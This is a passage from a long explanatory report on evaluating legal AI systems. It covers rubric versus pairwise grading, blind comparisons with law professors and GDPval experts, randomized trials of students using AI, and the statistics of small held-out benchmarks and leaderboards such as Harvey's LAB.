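Nagl objects that the prompts raised or lowered all six qualities together. Real drafts are more mixed, so one memo may analyse the fraud claim in depth but misquote the cap, while another may get every figure right but miss the claim. Rubrics are designed to record such differences in what an answer covers.

Yang and colleagues reply that benchmarks mostly evaluate models, so the differences that matter are those between model-written answers. They also had GPT-5.4 judge 1,500 pairs in which each answer was strong in some qualities and weaker in others. Its win rate was 0.58 with comparisons and 0.45 with rubrics, a gap similar to the one for neighbouring levels in the original experiment. No lawyers judged these mixed answers, so the reply doesn't show how human graders would handle such trade-offs.

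Nagl also objects that nobody had validated the rubrics against graded answers, so the experiment may have compared pairwise judgment with poor rubrics. Yang and colleagues point out that experts wrote the rubrics for BigLaw Bench, and that 67 of the 84 criteria in a sample of five rubrics match one of the six qualities. But most of those 67 concern completeness, so the rubrics may barely have measured judgment or nuance. Yang and colleagues accept that other rubrics might do better.

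Rubrics did better in a study of investment banking. The rubrics in *BankerToolBench* (2026) typically have far more criteria than those in BigLaw Bench, and bankers from several institutions had to agree on the criteria and their weights. Other bankers compared two pieces of AI work without knowing which model had produced each. Excluding ties, they preferred the model with the higher overall rubric score in 97.8% of comparisons between GPT-5.4 and Grok 4, whose scores were far apart, and in 75.9% of comparisons between GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, whose scores were closer.

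These percentages are based on which model had the higher average score across the benchmark, not on which of the two documents scored higher. Preferences are the standard here, so the percentages can't show that rubrics measure quality better than preferences do. But they do show that detailed rubrics can rank models in the order experts prefer.

The bankers also missed things in their comparisons. When the researchers asked them about checks they might have forgotten, many admitted that they had not checked whether key figures in a spreadsheet came from formulas or were typed in by hand. Bankers consider formulas essential. Typed-in figures look the same on the page but don't update when an assumption changes. A lawyer who compares two memos quickly could similarly overlook an invented bank loan.

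Nagl also objects that a bare preference gives no reasons, so the writer doesn't learn what to improve, and that an answer's rank depends on the other answers in the test. Yang and colleagues agree that rubrics are more useful for explaining a result and auditing it criterion by criterion.

### Ranking systems and explaining grades

Pairwise comparison suits a law firm that needs to rank several AI systems to choose between them. In the talk, Yang advised firms to collect preferences from their own lawyers instead of scoring the systems against a predefined playbook. The firm should ask all the systems for answers of similar length, or at least check whether the ranking changes when a different system gives the longer answers. It also needs enough comparisons, because one lawyer's choice is weak evidence.

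A rubric works better than pairwise comparison when someone has to justify a grade or decide whether a document is acceptable. If a memo loses points for misstating the deadline for claims, its author can check the contract and contest the deduction. If a grader prefers another memo, the author has nothing specific to contest, and the preferred memo may also have the wrong deadline.

Evaluators can combine the two methods. Lawyers could check both memos against a list of essential facts and authorities before choosing the better one, so that they are less likely to miss a serious error. Evaluators could also derive the criteria from preferences. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) used experts' choices between research reports to train a model to write rubrics. On new pairs of reports, the rubrics matched the experts' preference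 65.7% of the time, while two experts agreed 71.4% of the time. But if experts tend to choose longer reports, rubrics learned from their choices may also reward length, even if no criterion mentions it.

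## Blind comparisons of AI with human lawyers

Yang and colleagues compared AI answers only with other AI answers. An evaluator can instead compare an AI system's work with a lawyer's work on the same task by asking experts which they prefer, without telling them who wrote which. This method suits cases where experts dispute the right answer, because it doesn't require an answer key. But a preference for the AI's work is weak evidence of its quality unless the lawyer's work was good.

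### Sixteen contracts professors

Salinas and colleagues used this design to study the short answers that professors give first-year students after class. They invited all 60 professors who had taught contracts from a particular casebook in the previous four years, and 16 took part. The professors submitted typical student questions, and the researchers chose 40, with ten each on cases and statutes, on doctrine, on hypotheticals and on policy. In one hypothetical, someone offers $10,000 to the winner of a swimming race and revokes the offer when the swimmers are halfway through.

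Each professor answered ten questions submitted by colleagues, spending about three minutes on each and doing no research. Two AI systems, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, both from Google, answered all 40 questions. NotebookLM relies largely on the same model as Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the researchers also gave it the casebook. They asked both systems for about 90 words per answer, the average length of sample answers the professors had written earlier.

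The professors then made 2,918 choices between two anonymous answers, never judging their own. Some choices were between two AI answers. In comparisons between a professor's answer and an AI answer, the AI answer won 75.33% of the time on average. All 16 professors chose AI answers more often than their colleagues' answers, though one did so only 56% of the time. One professor's answers won about 3% of their comparisons with AI answers, while the most successful professor's won 51%.

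Win rates are only relative. The study's closest measure to an absolute standard is a flag that professors could put on any answer they thought would harm a student's learning. On average, they flagged 3.53% of AI answers and 12.06% of their colleagues' answers. Rates for individual authors ranged from 1% to almost 40%.

The professors answered quickly, as they would in office hours, and would presumably have done better with an hour and a library. Most of the questions were also uncontested. Their writers marked 24 of the 40 as having a clear answer, and only ten as depending on a vague standard or lacking a clear rule. The AI systems' lead was similar on those ten, but ten short questions are weak evidence about contested cases.

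### From agreement to a shared standard

A high win rate doesn't show why the professors preferred the AI answers, since one might like their clarity and another their caution. Salinas and colleagues argue that the professors were applying a shared professional standard. As evidence, they report how often two professors chose the same answer when comparing the same pair, one written by Gemini and one by another professor. Agreement averaged about 77% on policy questions, 68% on cases and statutes, and 65% on both hypotheticals and doctrine.

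Some agreement is unavoidable if everyone likes AI answers. Suppose two professors judge the same 160 pairs, and each chooses the AI answer 120 times, or 75% of the time. How often they agree depends on how far their 40 choices of the human answer overlap:

| How the two professors' choices relate | Both choose AI | Both choose the human | They disagree | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As different as possible | 80 | 0 | 80 | 50% |
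| Unrelated | 90 | 10 | 60 | 62.5% |
| Identical | 120 | 40 | 0 | 100% |

If two professors each prefer the AI answer in 75% of comparisons, they must agree at least 50% of the time. More generally, if p is the share of choices that favour the AI answer, the minimum agreement is |1 − 2p|. Salinas and colleagues treat agreement above this minimum as evidence of a common standard. But agreement is only that low if the two professors never reject the AI answer in the same comparison. If they chose purely by personal taste, their choices would be unrelated and they would agree 62.5% of the time.

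The published formulas have a more serious problem. They take p from the votes on a single pair of answers, and then compare the resulting minimum with the agreement in those same votes. Suppose ten professors vote on one pair:

| Votes for AI and for the human | Agreement between two professors | Minimum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 0 | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| 8 to 2 | 64% | 60% | 4 points |
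| 5 to 5 | 44% | 0% | 44 points |

With these formulas, agreement can never fall below the minimum, and it exceeds the minimum most when the professors are evenly split. If all ten chose by coin toss, agreement would average about 25 points above the minimum, so a result above the minimum doesn't show that the professors share a standard.

The professors' agreement is better compared with how often they would agree if their choices were unrelated, given Gemini's win rate for each group of questions. Gemini won 74.24% of its comparisons with professors on hypotheticals and 77.17% on cases and statutes, so unrelated choices would agree about 62% and 65% of the time. The professors agreed about three percentage points more often than that in both groups. On policy questions, where Gemini's win rate lay between those two, they agreed at least 12 points more often than unrelated choices would.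 On this rough calculation, the professors shared some basis for judging policy answers, but the evidence that they did so for the other questions is weak.

Legal experts can also disagree widely on such comparisons. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), two law graduates compared 180 pairs of legal arguments by different models. Both rated GPT-5.1 highest, but one rated Gemini 3 Pro significantly below the other models, while the second rated it roughly level with two of them.

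### Length and style

Even agreement well above chance doesn't show that the professors agreed about the law, because they may have reacted to the same surface features. Suppose half the human answers are much shorter than the AI answers, and every professor chooses the AI answer 90% of the time in those pairs and 60% of the time in the rest. The win rate is still 75%, but two professors agree 67% of the time instead of 62.5%, only because both respond to length.

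Salinas and colleagues checked seven features of the answers: length, organisation, nuance, legal references, confidence, readability, and teaching aids such as questions to the student. They fitted a model that predicts each choice from how the two answers differ on these features. Length had the largest effect. By their estimate, an answer one standard deviation longer than an otherwise similar one would win about 65% of the time. Answers that were easier to read or had more teaching aids did slightly worse.

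The AI answers won more often than these features predicted, and Salinas and colleagues infer that content explains part of the lead. That is plausible, but aspects of style that the features miss could also explain it. For example, the readability measure is a standard formula that doesn't measure fluent phrasing or evenness of tone. The check also used the answers as written, without changing their length or style. When Yang and colleagues reversed the lengths in their own experiment, they found that about two thirds of the lawyers' original preference depended on length. The professors could choose again after an editor gave the human and AI answers the same length and tone.

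Professors whose own answers did well chose AI answers about as often as the other professors did. This is evidence against the idea that AI answers impress only weaker judges, although 16 judges are too few to reliably detect a moderate difference.

The professors judged only the two Google systems, in August 2025. Salinas and colleagues ranked newer models with an LLM judge, Llama 4 Maverick, which made 42,652 comparisons. Claude Opus 4.7 came first, and every model beat the professors' average. The researchers conclude that the gap between the strongest models and the professors has widened. They tested Maverick on pairs of answers that the professors had seen, and it agreed with the majority of the other professors as often as the most typical professor did. But none of those pairs included an answer from a newer model. If Maverick favors longer answers, as the professors did, it would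 match their majority without judging the law as they do.

### Professional work in GDPval

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, applies the same design to longer tasks in 44 occupations, including law. Experienced professionals based its 1,320 tasks on their own work, and a task takes a professional about seven hours on average. Other experts in the same occupation compared the professional's work with an AI system's without being told which was which. They spent more than an hour on each comparison, while the lawyers in JudgmentBench spent about two minutes.

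Two experts agreed 71% of the time. In autumn 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with 47.6% of its work rated as good as the professional's or better, but much newer models have since replaced all those tested. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) reuses the tasks with an LLM judge in place of the experts. Its three candidate judges agreed with one another 72% to 77% of the time, but this doesn't show how often they would agree with a human expert.

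The public part of GDPval has 220 tasks, but only five for each occupation, including law. Each model completed each task three times and three experts graded each result, which gives 45 judgments of a model's legal work. Because these judgments cover only five tasks, one unusual task can move a model's legal score by up to 20 percentage points.

Experts may guess which work came from an AI system. Patwardhan and colleagues note that OpenAI's models often used em dashes, and that Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. In *Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (2025), a study of Indian law exams, graders often commented that the style of an AI script made them suspect a machine had written it. That suspicion could lower the grade, or raise it if the grader admires AI. Evaluators could ask graders to guess the author after each choice, and report results separately for the cases where graders guessed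 wrong.

A win rate counts a narrow loss and a disastrous one equally. Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts review work by GPT-5 that had lost to a professional's. They most often judged it acceptable but weaker. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including roughly 3% that were catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong. GPT-5 lost at most 61% of its comparisons, so catastrophic work made up less than 2% of its total. Even at a rate of 1.5%, a law firm that produces 1,000 memos a year could expect about 15 catastrophic ones. Nobody rated the professionals' losing work in the same way, so the figures don't show whether people make such mistakes less often.

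The time needed to find bad work also reduces the savings. A professional took 404 minutes on average for a task in the public set, and an expert took 109 minutes to review the AI version. Suppose the professional tries GPT-5 once, reviews the result, and does the whole task unaided unless the AI version is better, which happens 39% of the time. GPT-5 itself needs about four minutes, so the average is

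4 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

A professional using GPT-5 finishes only 1.12 times as fast as one working without it, although GPT-5 alone is 90 times as fast. The speedup might be larger if the professional repaired the AI version instead of starting again, but the estimate also leaves out the harm from any catastrophic error they miss in review.

### Law students with and without AI

Lawyers often use AI for help instead of handing over the whole task. A randomized trial can test the effect of this help by randomly choosing which participants work with AI. If the groups' results then differ by more than chance would explain, the AI caused the difference.

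In *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024) report the first such trial of legal analysis. They graded the work blind. The tasks were to write a complaint, a contract, part of an employee handbook and a client memo (Legal Futures, *AI helps lawyers complete work quicker, study finds*). In *Building a Better Lawyer*, Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues tested AI summaries of complaints and AI highlighting of important passages.

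In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026) tested o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, and Vincent AI, a tool that bases its answers on legal sources. Each student in the study did two tasks with each system and two without AI, according to Michigan Law (2025). The detailed figures below come from LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI* (2025), which covers an earlier version of the article.

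| Trial | Students | Help from | Quality | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | 60 | GPT-4 | Slight, uneven gains | 12% to 32% faster |
| Nielsen and colleagues | 206 | AI highlighting | No loss | 30% less |
| Nielsen and colleagues | 206 | AI summaries | No change | No change |
| Schwarcz and colleagues | 127 | o1-preview | 10% to 28% better on four of six tasks | 12% to 28% less on five tasks |
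| Schwarcz and colleagues | 127 | Vincent AI | 8% to 15% better on four of six tasks | 14% to 37% less on five tasks |

The only transactional task in the trial by Schwarcz and colleagues was a non-disclosure agreement, and neither o1-preview nor Vincent AI improved the quality of the students' work on it. The gains were mainly in litigation work. The students' work contained 11 hallucinations with o1-preview and three with Vincent AI.

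If the same person grades all the answers to a task in these trials, their severity affects both groups equally, but a preference for polished writing favours the group with AI help, whose writing is more often polished. This preference may have affected the results, because the gains were mostly in clarity, organisation and professionalism, while the evidence on accuracy was mixed. However, o1-preview also improved the depth of analysis in three tasks. Neither the article's abstract nor LawNext's account gives a figure for agreement between the graders, so it is hard to tell how much the gains depend on who graded.

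Accuracy is easier to measure in work with checkable answers. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports a trial of an AI assistant for reviewing debt cases in which the creditor asks the court to rule in its favor because the debtor never responded. Reviewers with the assistant were faster and more accurate. The researchers think this may be the first trial of AI in legal work to find a meaningful gain in both speed and accuracy.

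A 2026 trial at the University of Minnesota also tested what happens when AI is taken away. Nicholas Bednar and three colleagues gave about 100 students three tasks, described in Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*. The students first had up to 75 minutes to combine five sources into a statement of a legal rule, some with Gemini 2.5 Pro and some without. All of them then wrote a memo applying the rule to a client's problem without AI, and had 20 minutes to revise it with AI.

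Students who used AI for the first memo did 50% to 70% better on it, according to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*. They also did better on the second memo, which everyone wrote without AI. The researchers had expected early AI use to weaken the students' understanding but found no sign of that. In the revision, weaker memos often improved, but stronger ones sometimes got worse.

Part of that last pattern may come from the grading. A memo with a very high first grade probably had some luck with its grader and will tend to score lower the next time. If the grading has a reliability of 0.6, about the figure for a single grader of law exams, a memo graded ten points above average would be expected to score only six points above average when regraded unchanged. Both groups revised with AI, so the trial had no group revising without it from which to estimate the size of this effect.

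### Longer and negotiated work

Writing a 90-word answer about a swimming race is very different from handling the sale of a company, and evidence from GDPval suggests that the difference matters. The AI systems' win rates were highest on tasks of up to two hours and fell steadily as tasks got longer. GPT-5 also did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to 42% of their length, so that it had to work out what mattered and where to find it. Deal lawyers do much of that work before they start drafting. Newer models may cope better with longer tasks and shorter instructions, but a high win rate on short, fully described tasks can't show that they do.

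According to Ambrogi (2025), in *AI Tools Match or Exceed Human Lawyers in Contract Drafting Benchmark Study*, a study that compared AI tools with human lawyers also concluded that AI is best suited to routine, low-risk drafting, while complex commercial negotiations still need people.

Experts could compare an AI system's opening draft of the indemnity clause in the $50 million sale with a lawyer's, both written for the buyer. They would learn which draft reads better, but not whether the seller would accept it or turn to one of the three rival bidders. To test that, an evaluator could have the AI system and the lawyer each negotiate the same invented deal against the same opposing lawyer, who would not know which of them they were facing. Experts could then compare the two signed contracts. Signed wording normally reflects bargaining power as well as skill, but the buyer would have the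 same bargaining power in both negotiations.

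## What a small held-out test set can show

Evaluators usually rely on a held-out test set to predict how a system will do on new matters. How accurate that prediction is depends on how many tasks the set contains and how closely they resemble the new matters.

### One population for tests and future work

Held-out testing assumes that test cases and future cases are drawn at random from the same population. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a test's questions as a random sample from an infinite, unseen "super-population". The average score on the sample then estimates the average over the population, and the next case is another draw from it.

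Statisticians often work with a slightly weaker condition, exchangeability. Cases are exchangeable if shuffling them doesn't change the probability of any pattern of results. Suppose someone mixed a test's 120 tasks with a firm's next 120 and removed the dates. If the tasks were exchangeable, a lawyer who read all 240 could only guess which came from the test.

Questions about residential tenancies come close to this, at least until the law changes. For bespoke work, it is hard even to say what the population is. The sale of the $50 million company could be grouped with all company sales, with sales without insurance, or with sales that had three rival bidders. A system may do well in one of these groups and badly in another, and the facts of the deal don't determine which group's pass rate applies to it.

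Some test results don't need to generalize beyond the questions asked. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of a driving theory test whose questions are public, where the aim is to know those particular answers. But people buy legal AI systems for real work, so results on a fictional takeover do need to generalize.

### Counting one-of-a-kind tasks

Alan Turing and I. J. Good, who worked together on German ciphers in the Second World War, found a simple way to estimate how much of a population a sample has missed:

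share of future cases of an unseen type ≈ number of types seen exactly once / sample size

Suppose 90 of a test's 120 tasks are each the only one of their type. If the tasks are in random order, the last one is equally likely to be any of the 120, so the chance that its type had not come up before is 90/120, or 75%. If the next case is drawn the same way as the test tasks, the chance that its type is new is also about 75%.

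The estimate of how much future work is of an untested type is fairly precise if the tasks are a random sample. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) gives its worst-case average squared error as about 0.61 divided by the sample size. For 120 tasks, that means a typical error of at most about seven percentage points, which is precise enough to distinguish 75% from 50% but not to support a claim that the share is only 1%. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme* (2014) explains that no estimator of small shares is reliable in relative terms without assumptions about the population.

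One test task per type is also very little evidence. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the idea to types with fewer examples than a chosen minimum. If the other 30 tasks form 15 pairs and the evaluator wants at least two tests of each type, the estimated share of future work whose type has too few tests is 100%, because removing any task leaves at most one other of its type.

These figures depend heavily on what counts as a type. *harveyai/lab* (2026), a page on the benchmark distribution site Harbor, lists the names of the 1,251 public tasks in Harvey's LAB. In a sample of 200, only two tasks share a name once scenario numbers are dropped, and both ask for a limited partnership agreement. If each distinct name counts as a type, 198 of the 200 tasks are one of a kind, and the estimate is 99%. If the type is instead the opening verb, such as "draft", "extract" or "compare", only four are one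 of a kind, and the estimate is 2%.

Neither grouping would satisfy a lawyer. Harbor lists a motion for summary judgment and a charitable trust agreement that have little in common except the verb "draft". It also lists two tasks with different names that are probably much the same job, one on a counterparty's changes to a "SaaS agreement" and the other on changes to a "SaaS subscription agreement". Harvey also chose its tasks to cover many kinds of work, so the number of one-offs mainly reflects that choice. A firm could use the formula properly by drawing 120 of its own matters at random and having its lawyers group them.

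### When every case is new

If all 120 tasks are unique, the estimate is that 100% of future cases will be of an untested type. Any reason to trust the test must then come from features that cases share. The next company sale will have its own buyer and weak spot, but it will probably also have a cap on claims, a deadline for making them, and some contracts that need consents.

*Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces* (2022) extends the Good-Turing estimate to cases that are never identical by using distances instead of exact matches. The evaluator decides how to measure the distance between two cases and how close is close enough. The share of test cases with no close neighbour in the test set then estimates the chance that the next case will have no close neighbour there. The distance is hard to choose because two indemnity clauses can differ by a single "not" and mean opposite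 things.

*A Good-Turing estimator for feature allocation models* (2019) covers cases that each have several features. Suppose that 30 features, such as an earn-out (a part of the price that depends on later profits), each appear in exactly one of 120 test deals. The next deal should then bring 30/120 = 0.25 new features on average. So at least three quarters of future deals would have only features that the test had covered, even if no two deals were alike.

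A system can still handle each part correctly and fail on the combination. It may understand the earn-out and the cap but miss that the buyer can set its losses off against the earn-out and so recover money without suing. In Kane's chain of inferences, this is a problem of extrapolation.

### The leader's margin on 120 tasks

Legal test sets are small because they are expensive to make. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) cites an estimated cost of about $2 million for CUAD, a set of 510 contracts that law students labelled and experienced attorneys reviewed. LAB's private set has 120 tasks, five in each of 24 practice areas.

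On Vals AI's board of 19 November 2026, Gemini 4 Argon led with 27.08%. The standard error, which measures how much a score would typically vary from one random set of 120 tasks to another, is

√(0.271 × 0.729 / 120) ≈ 0.041

or about four percentage points. (The true figure may be slightly smaller, because each score averages the verdicts of two judges.) A 95% confidence interval runs from about 20% to 36%. As the highest of 44 noisy scores, 27.08% is probably also a little too high.

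An evaluator needs only two systems' scores to compare them with an unpaired test. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors, and a gap is significant at the usual 5% level if it exceeds 1.96 times that. The leader is 9.6 points ahead of the 11th-place model, which scored 17.50%, but the threshold for that pair is 10.5 points. It is 10.8 points ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra, which placed 12th with 16.25%, and the threshold there is 10.3 points. This test can therefore distinguish the leader only from models ranked about 12th or lower.

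Even these thresholds may be too low. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors in typical evaluation pipelines are 40% to 60% too small. If that held for LAB, the leader's standard error would be 7 to 10 points.

Results are also less certain when tasks are related. Miller found that accounting for related questions can triple the standard error. If results on LAB tasks from the same practice area have a correlation of 0.2, then with five tasks per area the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + 4 × 0.2), from 4.1 to 5.4 points. This matters for conclusions that extend beyond the 24 areas. Grupen and colleagues note that large firms have hundreds of distinct practices, and that LAB leaves out many types of task even within those 24.

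### What pairing adds

All the systems on the leaderboard did the same tasks, and an unpaired test ignores this. A paired test compares two systems task by task, so tasks that both pass or both fail cancel out. In the invented example below, one system passes 33 of 120 tasks and the other passes 22. The columns differ only in how many tasks both systems pass.

| | Large overlap | Small overlap |
|---|---|---|
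| Both pass | 20 | 8 |
| Only the leader passes | 13 | 25 |
| Only the rival passes | 2 | 14 |
| Neither passes | 85 | 73 |
| Chance of so uneven a split if the systems are equally good | 0.7% | 11% |

An unpaired test shows no significant difference between the leader and its rival in either column, and its result is the same for both. A paired test gives strong evidence that the leader is better when the overlap is large, because the rival then rarely succeeds where the leader fails.

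Real systems usually do overlap, since the same questions tend to be hard for them. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models, mostly on coding and mathematics, and found that the paired standard error of a difference is often about as large as the standard error of one model's score. If this holds for legal tasks, a gap of about eight points would be significant on LAB. The leader would then be distinguishable from Grok 4.7 in ninth place (18.33%), but still not from the seven models in between.

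A paired test needs each system's result on each task, but Vals AI's board gives only totals. Harvey and Vals AI could publish a table of passes and fails by task number without revealing anything about the private tasks. *evalci* (2026) describes free software for analysing results in that form.

Running each task several times would help too. Language models give different answers to the same request, and according to *evalci*, two runs of one model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. Wang separates this prediction noise from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Averaging several runs reduces only the prediction noise. On a coding test with 164 problems, the smallest significant gap fell from 11 points with an unpaired test to 8 with pairing, and to between 2 and 4 with pairing and averaging.

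Five runs of Gemini 4 Argon on LAB's 120 tasks would cost about $6,300 at Vals AI's figure of $10.55 per task, probably far less than writing enough new tasks to detect small differences between systems. But even a thousand runs would leave the uncertainty that comes from having only 120 tasks. By Wang's rule of thumb, a test with one run per task would need about 1,700 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference between systems near the leader's level.

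### Five tasks in one practice area

A bankruptcy lawyer may care only about the five bankruptcy tasks. Bowyer and colleagues show that the usual confidence interval, the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is unreliable for samples this small. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which contains the true pass rates reasonably compatible with the result.

| Tasks passed out of five | Usual interval | Wilson interval |
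|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 43% |
| 1 | −15% to 55% | 4% to 62% |
| 2 | −3% to 83% | 12% to 77% |
| 5 | 100% to 100% | 57% to 100% |

A system that fails all five test tasks may still pass four in ten similar tasks. If one system passes none of the five and another passes two, they could easily be equally good.

Small groups can also make a system appear to have strengths and weaknesses that it doesn't have. If its true pass rate were 27% in every area, it would by chance have no passes in about five of the 24 areas and three or more in about three. A reader might conclude that the system was very bad at tax and very good at real estate.

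This makes one of Harvey's early findings doubtful. In LAB's first results, from May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 led overall with a pass rate of 7.1%, but a different model led in each of three equal groups of practice areas. Grupen and colleagues take this as a sign of uneven abilities and advise firms to use several models. But each group can have had at most 40 of the 120 tasks. At a 7.1% pass rate, the leader would pass about three of them, so one or two tasks could have changed the order.

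Averaging over many models doesn't enlarge the sample of tasks. The 44 models on Vals AI's leaderboard passed an average of 30.5% of the five energy and natural resources tasks, compared with about 12% of tasks overall. With only five tasks, one easy task that every model passed would add 20 points to the area's average, so the 30.5% is weak evidence of how well the models handle energy law in general.

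Wang accepts that a single success can be convincing in extreme cases, such as the solution of an important open problem. A pass on a LAB task with 60 criteria is similarly good evidence that a system can do that sort of task at least once, since it is unlikely to pass by guessing. But a firm that plans to use the system every week needs a sample to estimate how often it succeeds.

### Two boards for one benchmark

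Standard errors measure how much a score could vary depending on which tasks happen to be in the set. They don't account for mistakes in the tasks or choices about how to run them. A confidence interval could not have revealed the 17 unsolvable criteria that Harvey removed for version 1.1, or the mismatched source document that it replaced.

Version 1.1 also changed the harness. A model that runs out of room for its working notes now gets a compressed version of them instead of failing, and one that stops without declaring the task finished gets a reminder. Vals AI reran every model and warns against comparing the new scores with the old ones. The criterion pass rate used to count only criteria that both judges passed. It is now the average of the two judges' rates, which gives higher figures.

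Artificial Analysis also tests models on 120 private LAB tasks from Harvey, but it uses different judges and its own scoring. A material hallucination reduces a task's score to zero. Nine of its top 15 models also appear on Vals AI's board. The table uses each model's best setting.

| Model | Vals AI | Artificial Analysis | Material hallucinations per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wonder | 23.75% | 10.0% | 0.89 |
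| Wonder Full | 23.33% | 13.1% | 0.62 |
| Qwen 4 Max | 21.25% | 9.4% | 0.36 |
| Grok 4.7 | 18.33% | 9.4% | 0.74 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 16.25% | 15.0% | 0.06 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 12.08% | 11.1% | 0.05 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.08% | 8.6% | 0.03 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.25% | 6.9% | 0.09 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 5.00% | 7.2% | 0.75 |

The rank correlation between Vals AI's and Artificial Analysis's scores is about 0.63. GPT-6.2 Astra is fifth of the nine models on Vals AI's board and first on Artificial Analysis's. The hallucination check probably explains much of the disagreement, because the top four models on Vals AI's board lose between 44% and 58% of their score, while the OpenAI models, which rarely hallucinate here, score about the same on both. Artificial Analysis's criterion pass rates, which the check doesn't affect, have a higher rank correlation with Vals AI's scores, about 0.81. With only nine models,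 though, the difference between the two correlations could be due to chance.

The check can't explain why Claude Fable 5.2, which hallucinates often, scores higher with Artificial Analysis. Artificial Analysis's harness may suit the model better. When Artificial Analysis launched its board in July, it described a harness without Harvey's own tools for producing documents, and the earlier Claude Fable 5 came first with 14.2%.

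Changing the harness can change a model's score by more than the leader's standard error. Harvey ran several models on the corporate-law part of APEX Agents, a benchmark from the data company Mercor, using its own harness instead of Mercor's. Kimi K3's score rose from 58.8% to 67.5% and Fable 5 gained 7.7%, while GPT-5.6 Sol lost 4.2%. A firm that uses a third harness can't assume that models will rank in the same order as on either leaderboard.

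### Practising on the same kind of task

Developers can raise a held-out score without seeing the held-out tasks, by training on similar ones. Harvey made Tenet by further training Kimi K3, a Chinese model with openly available weights, for long legal tasks. It used about 1,750 tasks built like LAB's. An LLM judge graded each attempt, and the training rewarded the share of criteria met, with a bonus for meeting all of them.

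Tenet passed almost twice as many of LAB's held-out tasks as Kimi K3, a gain of nine percentage points or about 11 tasks. A difference this size is near the limit of what an unpaired statistical test can detect. Harvey also took the base models' scores from Vals AI but did its own run of Tenet, with an added tool for declaring a task finished, so the harness may account for part of the gain. On a related benchmark of contract work, Harvey reports that Tenet completed 20% more tasks, which was one more task on a held-out set of 50, or two percentage points.

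The gain on LAB could mean Tenet became better at legal work. Tenet could also have learned how LAB's builders hide issues in a folder, which details their rubrics usually require, and how to lay out a memo so that an LLM judge finds those details. Lawyers also learn a particular partner's preferences, which is useful as long as the partner stays the same. The held-out set can't separate the two explanations because it follows the same conventions as the training tasks.

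Harvey reports that Tenet did substantially better than Kimi K3 on two benchmarks built by other companies, Mercor's APEX Agents and Redline Bench, a contract-negotiation benchmark from the legal company Crosby. Tenet had seen neither in training. The APEX Agents result is weaker evidence than it looks. Harvey's main comparison uses Mercor's published score for Kimi K3, and Harvey's harness alone raised that score by almost nine points. Mercor also helped Harvey build its training data, so the benchmark and the training data may share conventions. Redline Bench is a cleaner test because Harvey ran it in Crosby's standard set-up. On the hard questions of a legal and financial reasoning benchmark from Scale AI, Tenet scored 36.8% and Kimi K3 scored 36.0%, which is not a significant difference. Together, the results suggest that Tenet improved more at working through files and producing documents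 than at legal reasoning.

Other developers can practise in the same way, because Harvey published LAB's public tasks partly so that people could train on them, and built the private set to mirror them. A high score may partly reflect how much a developer has used the public tasks, and the boards don't show that amount.

### Invented clients

The best test tasks would be real client files, but lawyers have a duty to keep those confidential. A benchmark builder would need the client's consent, and even a private test may involve sending the documents to several AI companies. Removing names doesn't always help, because people can recognise a deal from its price, industry and date.

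Builders therefore test on fictional clients. LAB's tasks started from real matters, but Harvey produced fictional ones in quantity with what Grupen and colleagues call a "document and scenario generation pipeline". Harvey also used no customer data in training. This protects clients, but it means the test tasks are not a sample of real matters. LAB's private tasks are close to exchangeable with its public tasks because the same process made both, but neither set is exchangeable with a firm's files, which were not written to contain a chosen number of issues. A LAB score is therefore a good estimate of how a system will do on the next LAB task, but a much less certain guide to how it will do on the next client's work.

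### Getting closer to the work

Evaluators can write new private tasks after the systems are finished, so that no developer can have trained on them. But if the same builder writes them, developers still benefit from practice on that builder's earlier tasks. A second builder with different lawyers and a different rubric style is better. If a system's lead shrinks on the second builder's tasks, part of the lead came from familiarity with the first builder's. The evaluator should also run older systems on the new tasks. Otherwise, if the new tasks are easier, higher scores would look like progress.

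A developer can split its tasks by type of matter instead of at random, for example by keeping all bankruptcy tasks out of training and testing only on those. This measures how well the model handles a type of matter it wasn't trained on, which may describe most matters, based on the Good-Turing estimate. Outsiders can't run this test on a commercial model because they don't know what it was trained on.

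Reporting results by difficulty helps when a firm's mix of work differs from the benchmark's. Suppose a system passes 60% of routine tasks and 10% of hard ones. A benchmark with equal numbers of each would report 35%. A firm whose work is 80% routine could expect a pass rate of about 50%, while a firm whose work is 20% routine could expect about 20%. Lawyers should rate the difficulty before anyone runs the systems. Otherwise, they may rate tasks as hard because the systems failed them, which would make the results circular. Splitting 120 tasks evenly into three difficulty bands leaves 40 in each, so the pass rate for each band has a standard error of up to eight points.

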